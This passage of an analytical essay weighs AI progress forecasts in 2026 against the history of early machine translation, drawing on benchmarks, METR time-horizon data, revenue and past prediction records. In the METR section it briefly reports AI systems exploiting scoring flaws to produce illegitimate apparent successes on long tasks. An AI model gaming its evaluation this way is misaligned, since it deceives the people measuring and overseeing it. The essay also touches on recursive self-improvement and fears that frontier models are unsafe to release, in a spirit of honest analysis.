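Forecasters with less to sell have recently made the opposite mistake to Dostert's and underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. Length was measured by how long a task takes a person. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to more than about 40. Within two months a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. By November the best models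 could complete tasks that take a person about a work week. In early MT, by contrast, every dated forecast of success was too early. However, Cotra was forecasting a test result, and the dates for the boldest claims about AGI haven't arrived yet. It makes sense to discount a chief executive's date without discounting everyone else's by the same amount.

Forecasts today still have loosely defined targets, and "AGI" can mean nearly as many things as "useful translation" did. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that defining the term better wouldn't be enough, because AI ability has no scale on which each unit means the same improvement, as each degree does for temperature. Bar-Hillel's twenty-word sentence had the same problem, since the program looked almost finished by one count and little more than half finished by another. Lewis's argument counts equally against claims that AI is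 improving exponentially and claims that it has hit a wall, so it's a reason to give a forecast a wider range of dates rather than a later one.

### Good scores and unreliable work

IBM's audience in 1954 saw sentences that the designers had written for the program. Modern tests are much better, because the testers are usually outsiders and the models usually haven't seen the questions. But test scores still make the systems look more dependable than they are in use.

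*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

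Models probably fail at easy questions less often than these results suggest, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers also involved pictures. The failures still matter for a claim like Legg's, because his test includes a long search for such weaknesses. They also matter for long tasks, because a system that gets each step right 97% of the time and never notices its mistakes will finish twenty steps without an error only 54% of the time. Real systems catch some of their mistakes, or they could not finish long tasks.

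The same gap appears in work on satellite images. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked each model 226 questions, three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 206 correctly at least once and 193 correctly all three times. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, answered 142 correctly at least once but only 42 correctly all three times. In both studies the best models are far more consistent than the weak ones, which suggests that models become more reliable as they improve. The hand-written translation programs of the 1960s showed no comparable gain in reliability.

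Programming tests show a different weakness. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether the person who runs a software project would accept an AI's changes, a harder standard than producing code that runs. For the second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 developers each spent over 40 hours per task, using projects they maintain. A solution scores zero if it fails any essential requirement. Some requirements are unstated, as they are at work. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, a thorough programmer fixes both.

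The best model at the October launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 the following month. The launch figures also show how much a score depends on the choice of test:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
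| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |

Cognition deserves some credit for publishing the last row, since SWE-2 is its own model. Its earlier announcement, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), shows an even sharper contrast. On one version of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, SWE-2 scored 92.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9%. On a newer, harder version, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%. A buyer who had seen only the first comparison would have thought the two models about equal, much as a spectator could not have told the 1954 translation program from its more promising Soviet counterpart.

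AI systems also score low on private work. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used code licensed from companies, and the best system solved its tasks 38.8% of the time, though there were only ten tasks. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on the work of the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own general index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

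A forecaster should therefore expect a delay between a good test result and dependable unsupervised work. The delay may be shorter than it was for machine translation. The 1954 program could do almost nothing with an ordinary article, whereas a model that produces acceptable code nearly half the time is already useful to someone who checks the code.

### One general method in place of many rules

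Garvin's six rules worked on one language pair and, in the showpieces, almost on one sentence at a time. Georgetown soon dropped the design. In 2026, by contrast, companies routinely extend existing systems. Cognition made SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, another company's model, and the added training raised scores by five or six points on many tests.

The same systems also do well at very different things. Jaeho Lee breaks Epoch's index down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. Lee argues that the leaders have different strengths, but the gap in software is only three points. The 2025 translation results also showed that a general model can now beat most systems built only for translation.

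One of the main reasons machine translation progressed slowly was that success in one subject did not readily transfer to another. The Montreal group's success with weather forecasts, for example, did not carry over to aviation manuals. A developer in 2026 who wants a model to handle a new subject can often use the existing one or train it further, which removes this obstacle.

But the method works better for some tasks than others. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick, reliable way to recognise success. A computer can run a program or check a proof, but nobody can quickly tell whether a new research direction was a good choice. General methods are therefore a reason to expect earlier dates mostly for work that someone can check.

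### Task length as a measure of progress

Early MT had no measure of ability that anyone followed from year to year. AI has several, and the best known is METR's chart of task lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled people to do well-defined tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

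*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is how long a task takes a person, *p*(*t*) is the AI's chance of completing it, and *k* determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, a quarter as long if *k* is 1. Neither horizon measures how long the AI works, and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person.

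*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had calculated slower rates from older data. The last column of the table extends each rate from a 40-hour week in November 2026 to a 2,000-hour working year, which takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings.

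| Period measured | Doubling time | Growth per year | One working year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record, as of January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6 times | December 2029 |
| Since 2023, as of January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times | Late 2028 |
| As of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | Summer 2028 |

These dates are calculated from the trend, which could speed up or slow down. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, but it had not slowed by November.

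The growth rate seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, since a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it had, that might change the doubling time as well.

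The meaning of the doublings is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Scoring is also a problem on very long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that human reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours illegitimate, because the AI had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

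Early MT shows how a rising number can mislead. Georgetown's dictionary had 250 entries in 1954, and Reifler's group in Seattle had compiled about 200,000 by the time its project ended in 1962. That 800-fold increase in eight years, a doubling about every ten months, did little to bring good translation closer. METR's chart is better evidence because it is based on completed tasks, whereas a dictionary is only one part of a translation system. But popular accounts go well beyond what the chart measures. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people endlessly reposting screenshots of it to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the workforce, a conclusion METR warns against.

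Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the best case against extrapolating the chart. At 80% success, estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own employees' work, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had already cautioned that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs. If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would trail the tests by about five doublings, a modest delay of about 18 months at the current rate. But Naam argues that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the tests implied.

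Someone who trusts the chart could reply that employees give better models harder and vaguer work, which would make progress inside a company look slower than it is. Four months of data from one company can't settle this. If the ratio keeps growing, the dates in the table are a poor guide to ordinary work, even if they are accurate for METR's tasks.

### Whether the hardest part is still to come

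Bar-Hillel was right that the last part of machine translation would be the hardest, because the method that solved the easy cases could not handle the hard ones. The corresponding worry in 2026 is that AI has mastered work that can be checked, but that work requiring judgement will need a different method.

METR's November update included tasks meant to test this. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models assessed philosophical arguments and did worse than people. OpenAI found a similar gap on tasks its own employees had set. Cognition reports related problems with the coding agent it sells, which struggles to infer what users want and to foresee the long-term effects of its changes. Patel's complaint that models can't learn on the job as people do fits the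 same pattern. Together, these problems look uncomfortably like Yngve's "semantic barrier" of 1963.

On the other side, models' judgement appears to be improving too. METR's researchers now rate designs from models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it a year earlier. No translation program of the 1960s made comparable progress on what Bar-Hillel said it lacked. The history of machine translation also gives reason to doubt confident lists of what machines will find hard. Yngve saw the field's ranking of its problems reverse within about fifteen years, and programs eventually gained the knowledge of the world that Bar-Hillel thought they could never have, by training on enough text.

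Both sides can accept all of this evidence and still disagree about whether more of the same training will produce good judgement. If it will, the remaining work is large but familiar, and people can roughly estimate how long it will take. Otherwise, nobody knows what is missing, and any date is a guess, as Dostert's was. One year of improvement is evidence that more training will work, but doesn't establish it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of task to remain hard to measure, so forecasters may not find out soon.

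### Problems that nobody had solved

The designers of the 1954 demonstration already knew the translation of every sentence in it, which let them build the right answers into the dictionary. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. They also proved a more general version, which Kelly and colleagues mention as an example of how far the best models have come. No one had these proofs beforehand, so no one could have built them into Claude.

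The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and the people who maintain Lean certified it the next day. The usual suspicions about a demonstration, such as stored answers, generous judges and texts prepared in advance, therefore don't apply. Progress was also fast. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems.

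Results are easiest to check in mathematics, so success there is the weakest evidence of judgement. A company also chooses which discoveries to announce, and outsiders rarely hear how many problems its models failed to solve. Alpöge says he guided the approach until near the end, so the proof isn't evidence that an AI can run a research programme alone.

The proof refutes the idea that these systems can only repeat what people already know. Anyone whose long timeline depended on that idea should shorten it, particularly for research in mathematics and other subjects where a computer can check the result. The proof is much weaker evidence about when AI could run a clinic.

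### AI that speeds up AI research

The 1954 program could not help anyone write a better one. AI now writes code for AI researchers, and each improvement may bring the next one sooner. Machine translation offers no precedent for this, so a forecaster can't use its delay ratios to estimate how much the effect matters.

METR estimates that Anthropic has recently been progressing about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He thinks full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better successors, could be less than a year away. He also acknowledges that counting only the models Anthropic has released gives a reading more favourable to sceptics, with a single jump in the spring of 2026 and no other change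 of pace. The steady acceleration appears only when unreleased models are included, and outsiders can't test those.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the process into three steps. Better AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, so he expects AI to automate AI research sooner. He is less sure that an explosion would follow, because experiments need computing power as well as researchers. A doubling of speed rules out the view that computing power was already the limit, but computing power could become the limit later. He also thinks some recent progress came from reinforcement learning making AI easier to improve, which would have helped human researchers too.

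Much depends on the work that AI doesn't speed up. If coding takes a share *c* of researchers' time and AI makes it *s* times faster, research as a whole speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *c*) + *c* ÷ *s*)

If coding takes up half of research time and becomes four times faster, research goes 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Readers discussing an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, reach the same limit, and one describes testing many more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. METR's estimate of a doubling is therefore either close to this limit or a sign that AI is now doing more than coding, and the unredacted evidence doesn't show which.

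People who had studied the question were surprised. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. The feature is a reason to expect earlier dates for AI research itself, though how much earlier is still disputed.

### Customers and their money

A few government agencies funded early MT and were effectively its only customers. They kept paying for years without receiving a translation they liked, so their spending reflected their hopes more than the quality of the product. Most AI customers today, by contrast, can cancel within weeks.

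Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Todd asked whether Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, could keep that up as it became the largest part of the total. Figures in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) partly answer this. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $17 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, but only 47% more than in the previous quarter. At that quarterly rate, revenue would grow less than fivefold in a year.

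ALPAC counted about $20 million in American government spending on MT over ten years. Prices have risen roughly elevenfold since then, so that is about $220 million today, or roughly what Anthropic takes in each day.

Revenue is good evidence that the systems are useful now, which ALPAC could not find for MT. It is weak evidence about AGI, because a business may pay for a tool that is wrong half the time if its output is easy to check. Some customers are also paying to experiment, as the CIA was. Forecasters can mainly infer from revenue that AI is unlikely to vanish for lack of practical use, even if the most ambitious predictions fail.

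### What could play ALPAC's part

The agencies that asked for ALPAC's advice controlled nearly all the American funding for MT. No committee in AI advises funders with that much control. METR comes closest to doing ALPAC's investigative work, but it has no funders to advise. It also can't always publish its evidence the way ALPAC did when it printed four bad translations of the same article.

Investors are the most obvious counterpart to the agencies that funded machine translation, because they could withdraw for the same reason. According to Fortune, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The commitments make sense if growth continues, but they would become a serious danger if customers decided that the technology had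 stopped improving. Several companies depend on the same expectations, so they could lose support at the same time. Such a collapse would delay AGI, though paying customers would probably sustain part of the work, as a few users of rough translations did after 1966.

A shortage of chips or electricity could slow AI even while everyone still believed in it and had money to spend. The slowdown in growth predicted in *METR Time Horizons* is an example. A company can shift computing power into reinforcement learning for a while, but once it has shifted most of what it can, further growth requires more chips and more power to run them. Davidson's worry about experiments also concerns the supply of chips and power. Shortages would probably lengthen timelines without ending the work, and forecasters can see them coming more easily than a change of mood among investors.

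Governments could also step in, or companies could stop voluntarily. In 1966, agencies withdrew money from MT because its results disappointed them. Mowshowitz, by contrast, wants the leading companies to stop because he expects self-improving AI to kill everyone, and he suggests that Congress should demand to see what Anthropic knows. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported in November that many employees of the two companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some want training to stop.

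The reason for a halt would matter to anyone scoring forecasts. If regulators stopped AI development in 2027 because it was going too fast, "AGI 2027" would still fail, and a careless historian might group it with Dostert's forecast. But the two failures would support opposite conclusions about how well the forecasters had understood the technology. A forecaster can avoid this confusion by giving one probability that AI will reach the ability if work continues, and another that someone will stop the work first.

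### The features side by side

Several rows in the table overlap, and the rows are not equally important. "Disputed" means informed people disagree about whether AI now resembles early MT in that respect.

| Feature | Early MT | AI in 2026 | Comparison | Effect on a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters who gain from optimism | Dostert, Lukjanow, the Air Force's contractors | Company leaders and investors, with some outside checks | Shared | Discount their dates |
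| Loosely defined targets | "Useful translation" | "AGI" | Shared | Less certainty about any date |
| Better on tests than in use | Almost useless outside the chosen sentences | Useful but inconsistent, especially on unstated requirements | Shared, with a smaller gap | Later for unsupervised work |
| Hardest part still to come | Meaning and knowledge of the world | Perhaps judgement and learning on the job | Disputed | Much later if it needs a new method |
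| Generality of the method | Hand-written rules for one language pair | The same models for many tasks | Different | Earlier |
| Ability measured over years | No agreed measure | Task lengths that double every few months | Different, but its meaning for ordinary work is disputed | Earlier for tasks that can be checked |
| Results on unsolved problems | None | The Riemann hypothesis | Different | Earlier for mathematics and similar research |
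| Help with its own development | None | Perhaps twice the speed at one company | Different, but the size is disputed | Earlier for AI research |
| Paying users | Agencies that also funded the research | Customers who can cancel | Different | Less chance of complete abandonment |
| Source of money | A few agencies | Revenue and private investment | Different | No single decision could end it, but investors could leave together |
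| Likely reason for a halt | Disappointing results | Disappointed investors, shortages, or fear of what AI can do | Disputed | Needs its own probability |

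## Deciding how much weight the episode deserves

AI in 2026 resembles early machine translation in some ways but not others, so a forecaster can neither ignore the episode nor expect the same outcome. How much the episode should change a forecaster's probabilities depends partly on whether Dostert's forecast was typical. If most AI forecasts have predicted advances too early, his fits a known pattern, but if they have missed in both directions, his is a misleading example.

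### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 published predictions, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. The dates often differed by fifty years. More than a third of them put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when the forecaster was writing. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that AI researchers expect AI just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it.

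Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts predicted no differently from non-experts, is wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how people arrived at their predictions, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a piece with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could make it only because the data were public. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions, people working specifically on AGI chose a date 10 to 25 years away 54% of the time, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. These sparse data suggest that people who had staked their careers on AGI expected it sooner.

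Forecasts still cluster around two decades after the correction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that even the 2023 survey's median of 2047, which was 13 years earlier than the previous year's, was 24 years away. The LEAP panel's median of 2050, given in 2026, was also 24 years away. If people keep answering "about twenty years" regardless of the year, we can learn little about progress from their answers. Hassabis's forecast of two or three years clearly breaks the pattern, but that doesn't make it right.

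Fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, but this is weaker evidence against AI forecasting than it seems. Until human-level AI exists, every dated prediction of it is either still open or wrong, so all the expired ones will have failed even if a later one comes true. Anyone who wants to know how well people forecast AI has to look at forecasts of smaller milestones, which could already have come true.

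Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for the poor forecasts has held up better than their statistics. Experts judge well when they soon learn whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI never do. The paper also separates "grind", the work that more money and effort will finish, from insight, which nobody knows how to schedule. Its example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis. Fourteen years later an AI helped to prove it, so a problem can move from insight to grind without anyone predicting when.

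### Quotations that people remember

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts*, traced many famous predictions to their original sources. He puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and some predictions from that period were as bold as their reputation. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would transform science around 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994.

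Other quotations are less reliable. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment, because machines would have less of an advantage there. The most extreme forecast of the period was for a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". Life magazine attributed it to Marvin Minsky in 1970, but he vehemently denied having said it, and the reporter also got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

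Ordinary researchers were more cautious than these quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away, and only 27% expected it within 20. At a public panel discussion in 1961, Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade John Pierce, a sceptic who later chaired ALPAC, to be more hopeful about computers. Pierce replied that these were nice bets and asked whether he would live that long.

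People retell a failed forecast because it is funny, whereas a forecast that came true soon sounds obvious. The effect on the record can be large. Suppose that forecasters make 100 predictions and 40 come true. If later writers repeat half of the 60 failures but only a tenth of the successes, a reader will find 30 failures and 4 successes, and conclude that such forecasts succeed 12% of the time instead of 40%. (These numbers are invented.)

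Collections of AI predictions have a similar problem. Muehlhauser examined an edited version of Armstrong and Sotala's data, in which 46 of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who built the collection moved in the same circles as the futurists and found their predictions easily. Muehlhauser therefore advises against drawing strong conclusions from the data. Early machine translation, by contrast, has a thorough record, but people made that record partly because the work failed.

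### Surveys and tournaments

A survey avoids much of this bias, because someone collects all the forecasts beforehand and can later score every one. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Levermore (2023) scored the answers after six and a half years. As a group, the researchers were neither too hopeful nor too cautious. By his count AI had reached 10 milestones, when they had expected about 9. Their average squared error was 0.21, and it would have been worse if they had made every wait 1.5 times longer (0.26) or shorter (0.29).

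Three of the 32 milestones were about translation. The researchers gave even odds that AI would translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2023, learn a new language from subtitled films by 2026, and decipher an unknown language from a text like the Rosetta Stone by 2036. In the full list published by the think tank Rethink Priorities, Levermore marked all three as unmet in February 2023. He based the first judgment partly on three friends who thought they could translate better than the software, evidence he called questionable. By 2025, machines were beating professional translators in most of the language pairs that WMT tested. For those languages, the researchers' seven-year forecast was too early by at most about two years, a much smaller error than Dostert's.

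The forecasts were inaccurate when Grace repeated the same survey in 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander counts nine milestones that AI had reached by early 2023, all before the new median forecasts. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening that early. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, AI beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027.

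Alexander suspects that many respondents were choosing a delay that sounded reasonable. Six years passed between the two surveys, and the typical forecast date moved back by three. People who always answer "six years" will look accurate only if asked about six years before the event, so the good score in 2016 may be partly luck.

Forecasters in tournaments, which recruit people with forecasting experience, have lately erred mostly by underestimating AI. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, describes a 2021 contest in which skilled forecasters predicted that the best model would score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The best model scored 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on the 38 questions with known answers from a larger 2022 tournament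 with 169 participants. Superforecasters gave the four AI results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while subject experts gave them 24.6%.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. Experts expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.6 million tonnes in 2024, but the machines captured 0.01 million. On average, individual forecasters also failed to beat two crude rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend.

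The table collects forecasts that missed in each direction. Several rows come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which scored forecasts from 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI. The row for the scenario *AI 2027* comes from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, and the row on hard programming problems comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

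| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion (Simon, 1957) | By 1967 | 1997 | Too optimistic |
| Best player of the video game Angry Birds (2016 survey) | 2020 | Not by 2023 | Too optimistic |
| Folding laundry as well as the best people (2016 survey) | 2021 or 2022 | Not by 2023 | Too optimistic |
| Proving theorems fit for top journals (2016 survey) | 2066 | 2026, with human guidance | Too cautious |
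| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (2022 tournament) | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 | Too cautious |
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (*AI 2027*) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too optimistic |
| Cybench, a hacking test (2025 survey) | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% | Too cautious |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (2025 survey) | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too cautious |
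| Americans who call technology the country's main problem (2025 survey) | 2% by end of 2025 | About 0.6% | Too high |
| Hard programming problems (LEAP, late 2025) | 33% solved by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed | Too cautious |

The last row is based on only 15 problems, of which the model solved five, so one lucky answer would change the score by almost seven points. Even without that row, the pattern since 2021 is that forecasters have mostly underestimated AI in language and mathematics, while progress in robotics and some games has taken longer than they expected. The early machine translation forecasts are therefore not representative of AI forecasts in general, especially recent ones.

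Mathematics produced the largest surprise. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median forecast was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Within fifteen months of that survey, AI had helped to solve two: the Riemann hypothesis and the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that mathematicians at OpenAI directed 10,000 AI agents to the result that settled the Navier–Stokes problem.

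Many of the doubters had relied on a base rate: mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That is about 4% a year, or 9% by the end of 2027, close to the experts' 10%. The calculation was correct, but the rate came from a period without capable AI. Forecasts on a Metaculus page that isinlor (2020) set up were similar in late 2025, with a median date of September 2031 for the next solution. One miss doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated, but it is consistent with the series of underestimates in the table.

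None of this shows that the short AGI timelines are right, because someone can predict next year's test scores accurately and still be wrong about what they lead to. In the 2022 tournament, people who forecast the near-term questions well held no distinctive view of the long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 test scores about as well as those who expected it later.

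### Three ways to turn the history into a number

A forecaster can use past cases in at least three ways, each to answer a separate question. The numbers in the three examples below are illustrative.

The simplest method is a base rate. Suppose a forecaster finds ten past promises of a working product within five years, and two of the products arrived on time. Dividing gives 20%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be higher or lower. The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, allows for this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

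(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2) = 3 ÷ 12 = 25%

If machine translation isn't among the ten, adding it as one more failure gives 3 ÷ 13, or 23%, so the best-documented failure in the field lowers the estimate by two percentage points. If the forecaster had 100 cases and 20 successes, adding it would lower the estimate by only about a fifth of a point. With no other cases, the rule gives 1 ÷ 3, or 33%, but two of the three cases in that calculation are imaginary.

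The rule assumes that the cases are independent, that they all had the same unknown chance of success, and that the forecaster considered all values of that chance equally likely before seeing any cases. Independence is easy to violate. Someone who counts Dostert, Reifler and Lukjanow as three separate failures gets 3 ÷ 15, or 20%, although all three failed at the same problem with similar methods. The rule also ignores anything specific to the new case. Alexander cites a comparison across 1,373 yes-or-no Metaculus questions in which forecasters who studied each question did much better than the rule, though their advantage was smaller on the 56 questions about AI.

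A forecaster can also treat insiders' optimism as evidence. Suppose the forecaster thinks, before hearing from any insider, that a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving within five years. Suppose too that insiders sound confident 80% of the time when a milestone really is that close, and 40% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 80 ÷ 40 = 2. To apply it, turn the probability into odds and multiply:

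1 to 9 becomes 2 to 9, and 2 ÷ (2 + 9) = 18%

So optimism from people with a stake in the outcome raises the probability only modestly. Machine translation matters because insiders sounded confident when the milestone was far away. If this persuades the forecaster that insiders sound confident about distant milestones 60% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the result to 13%. If insiders are equally likely to sound confident whether the milestone is near or distant, the ratio is 1 and their opinion changes nothing. Their confidence would lower the estimate only if they were more confident about distant milestones than about near ones, which would be strange.

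This method assumes that the 10% doesn't already reflect what insiders think, which is hard to ensure when their forecasts are in the news every week. It also counts all the insiders' forecasts as a single piece of evidence. If ten insiders draw on the same test results and the forecaster doubles the odds for each, the 10% becomes 99%, even though all ten could be making the same mistake.

The third method suits someone who has two complete pictures of the future and can't decide between them. In one, AI is like early machine translation, the remaining problems need a method nobody has found, and the milestone has a 5% chance. In the other, current trends continue, and it has a 50% chance. The forecaster gives each picture a weight and takes the average:

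| Weight on history | Weight on trend | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 50% | 36.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% | 18.5% |

The weight is the probability that the historical picture is right. In this example, each 0.1 change in weight changes the estimate by 4.5 percentage points. Two people can agree about everything that would happen in either picture and still end up 18 points apart, because one thinks more training will give AI good judgement and the other doesn't. The method assumes that the two pictures cover all the possibilities, so its estimate always stays between 5% and 50%, however strong the evidence becomes.

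Running all three calculations in sequence counts some of the evidence twice. The result looks more careful than any single calculation, but nobody can tell how much of it comes from the repetition. For example, doubling the odds for insider optimism raises the 23% base rate to 37.5%, and mixing that with the 5% picture, which gets a weight of 0.7, gives about 15%. Machine translation has lowered this estimate twice, first as the eleventh case in the base rate and again as the model for the 5%. Adding the 50% trend estimate to the mixture after counting insider optimism can instead raise the estimate twice on much the same evidence, since insiders are optimistic largely because of the trend.

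A forecaster should choose the calculation that best fits the evidence and use the others as rough checks. The base rate is the natural choice when there are many comparable cases. If there are few and people dispute whether the old obstacles still apply, as with AGI, the mixture is more honest because the forecaster states the disputed judgement openly as the weight.

### How people misuse the episode

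The usual sign that someone is judging from a single case is that they can't offer a second. Someone who says only "They said the same about translation in 1954" has a reason to look for more cases but hasn't looked for them. A simple test is to offer a case where AI progress beat the forecast, such as the Olympiad gold medal that superforecasters thought had a 2.3% chance. If the speaker objects that one example proves nothing, the same objection applies to machine translation.

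People who call Dostert and his colleagues fools are judging with hindsight. They know that ambiguity was the obstacle and assume that everyone should have seen it. Muehlhauser tried to guess what he would have believed in the 1960s. He thinks he might well have been swept up in the hype after fewer than 15 hours of reading and some conversations with Simon and Minsky, but would probably have been as cautious as Pierce after more than 40 hours. He admits that he can't know, because he can't forget what happened.

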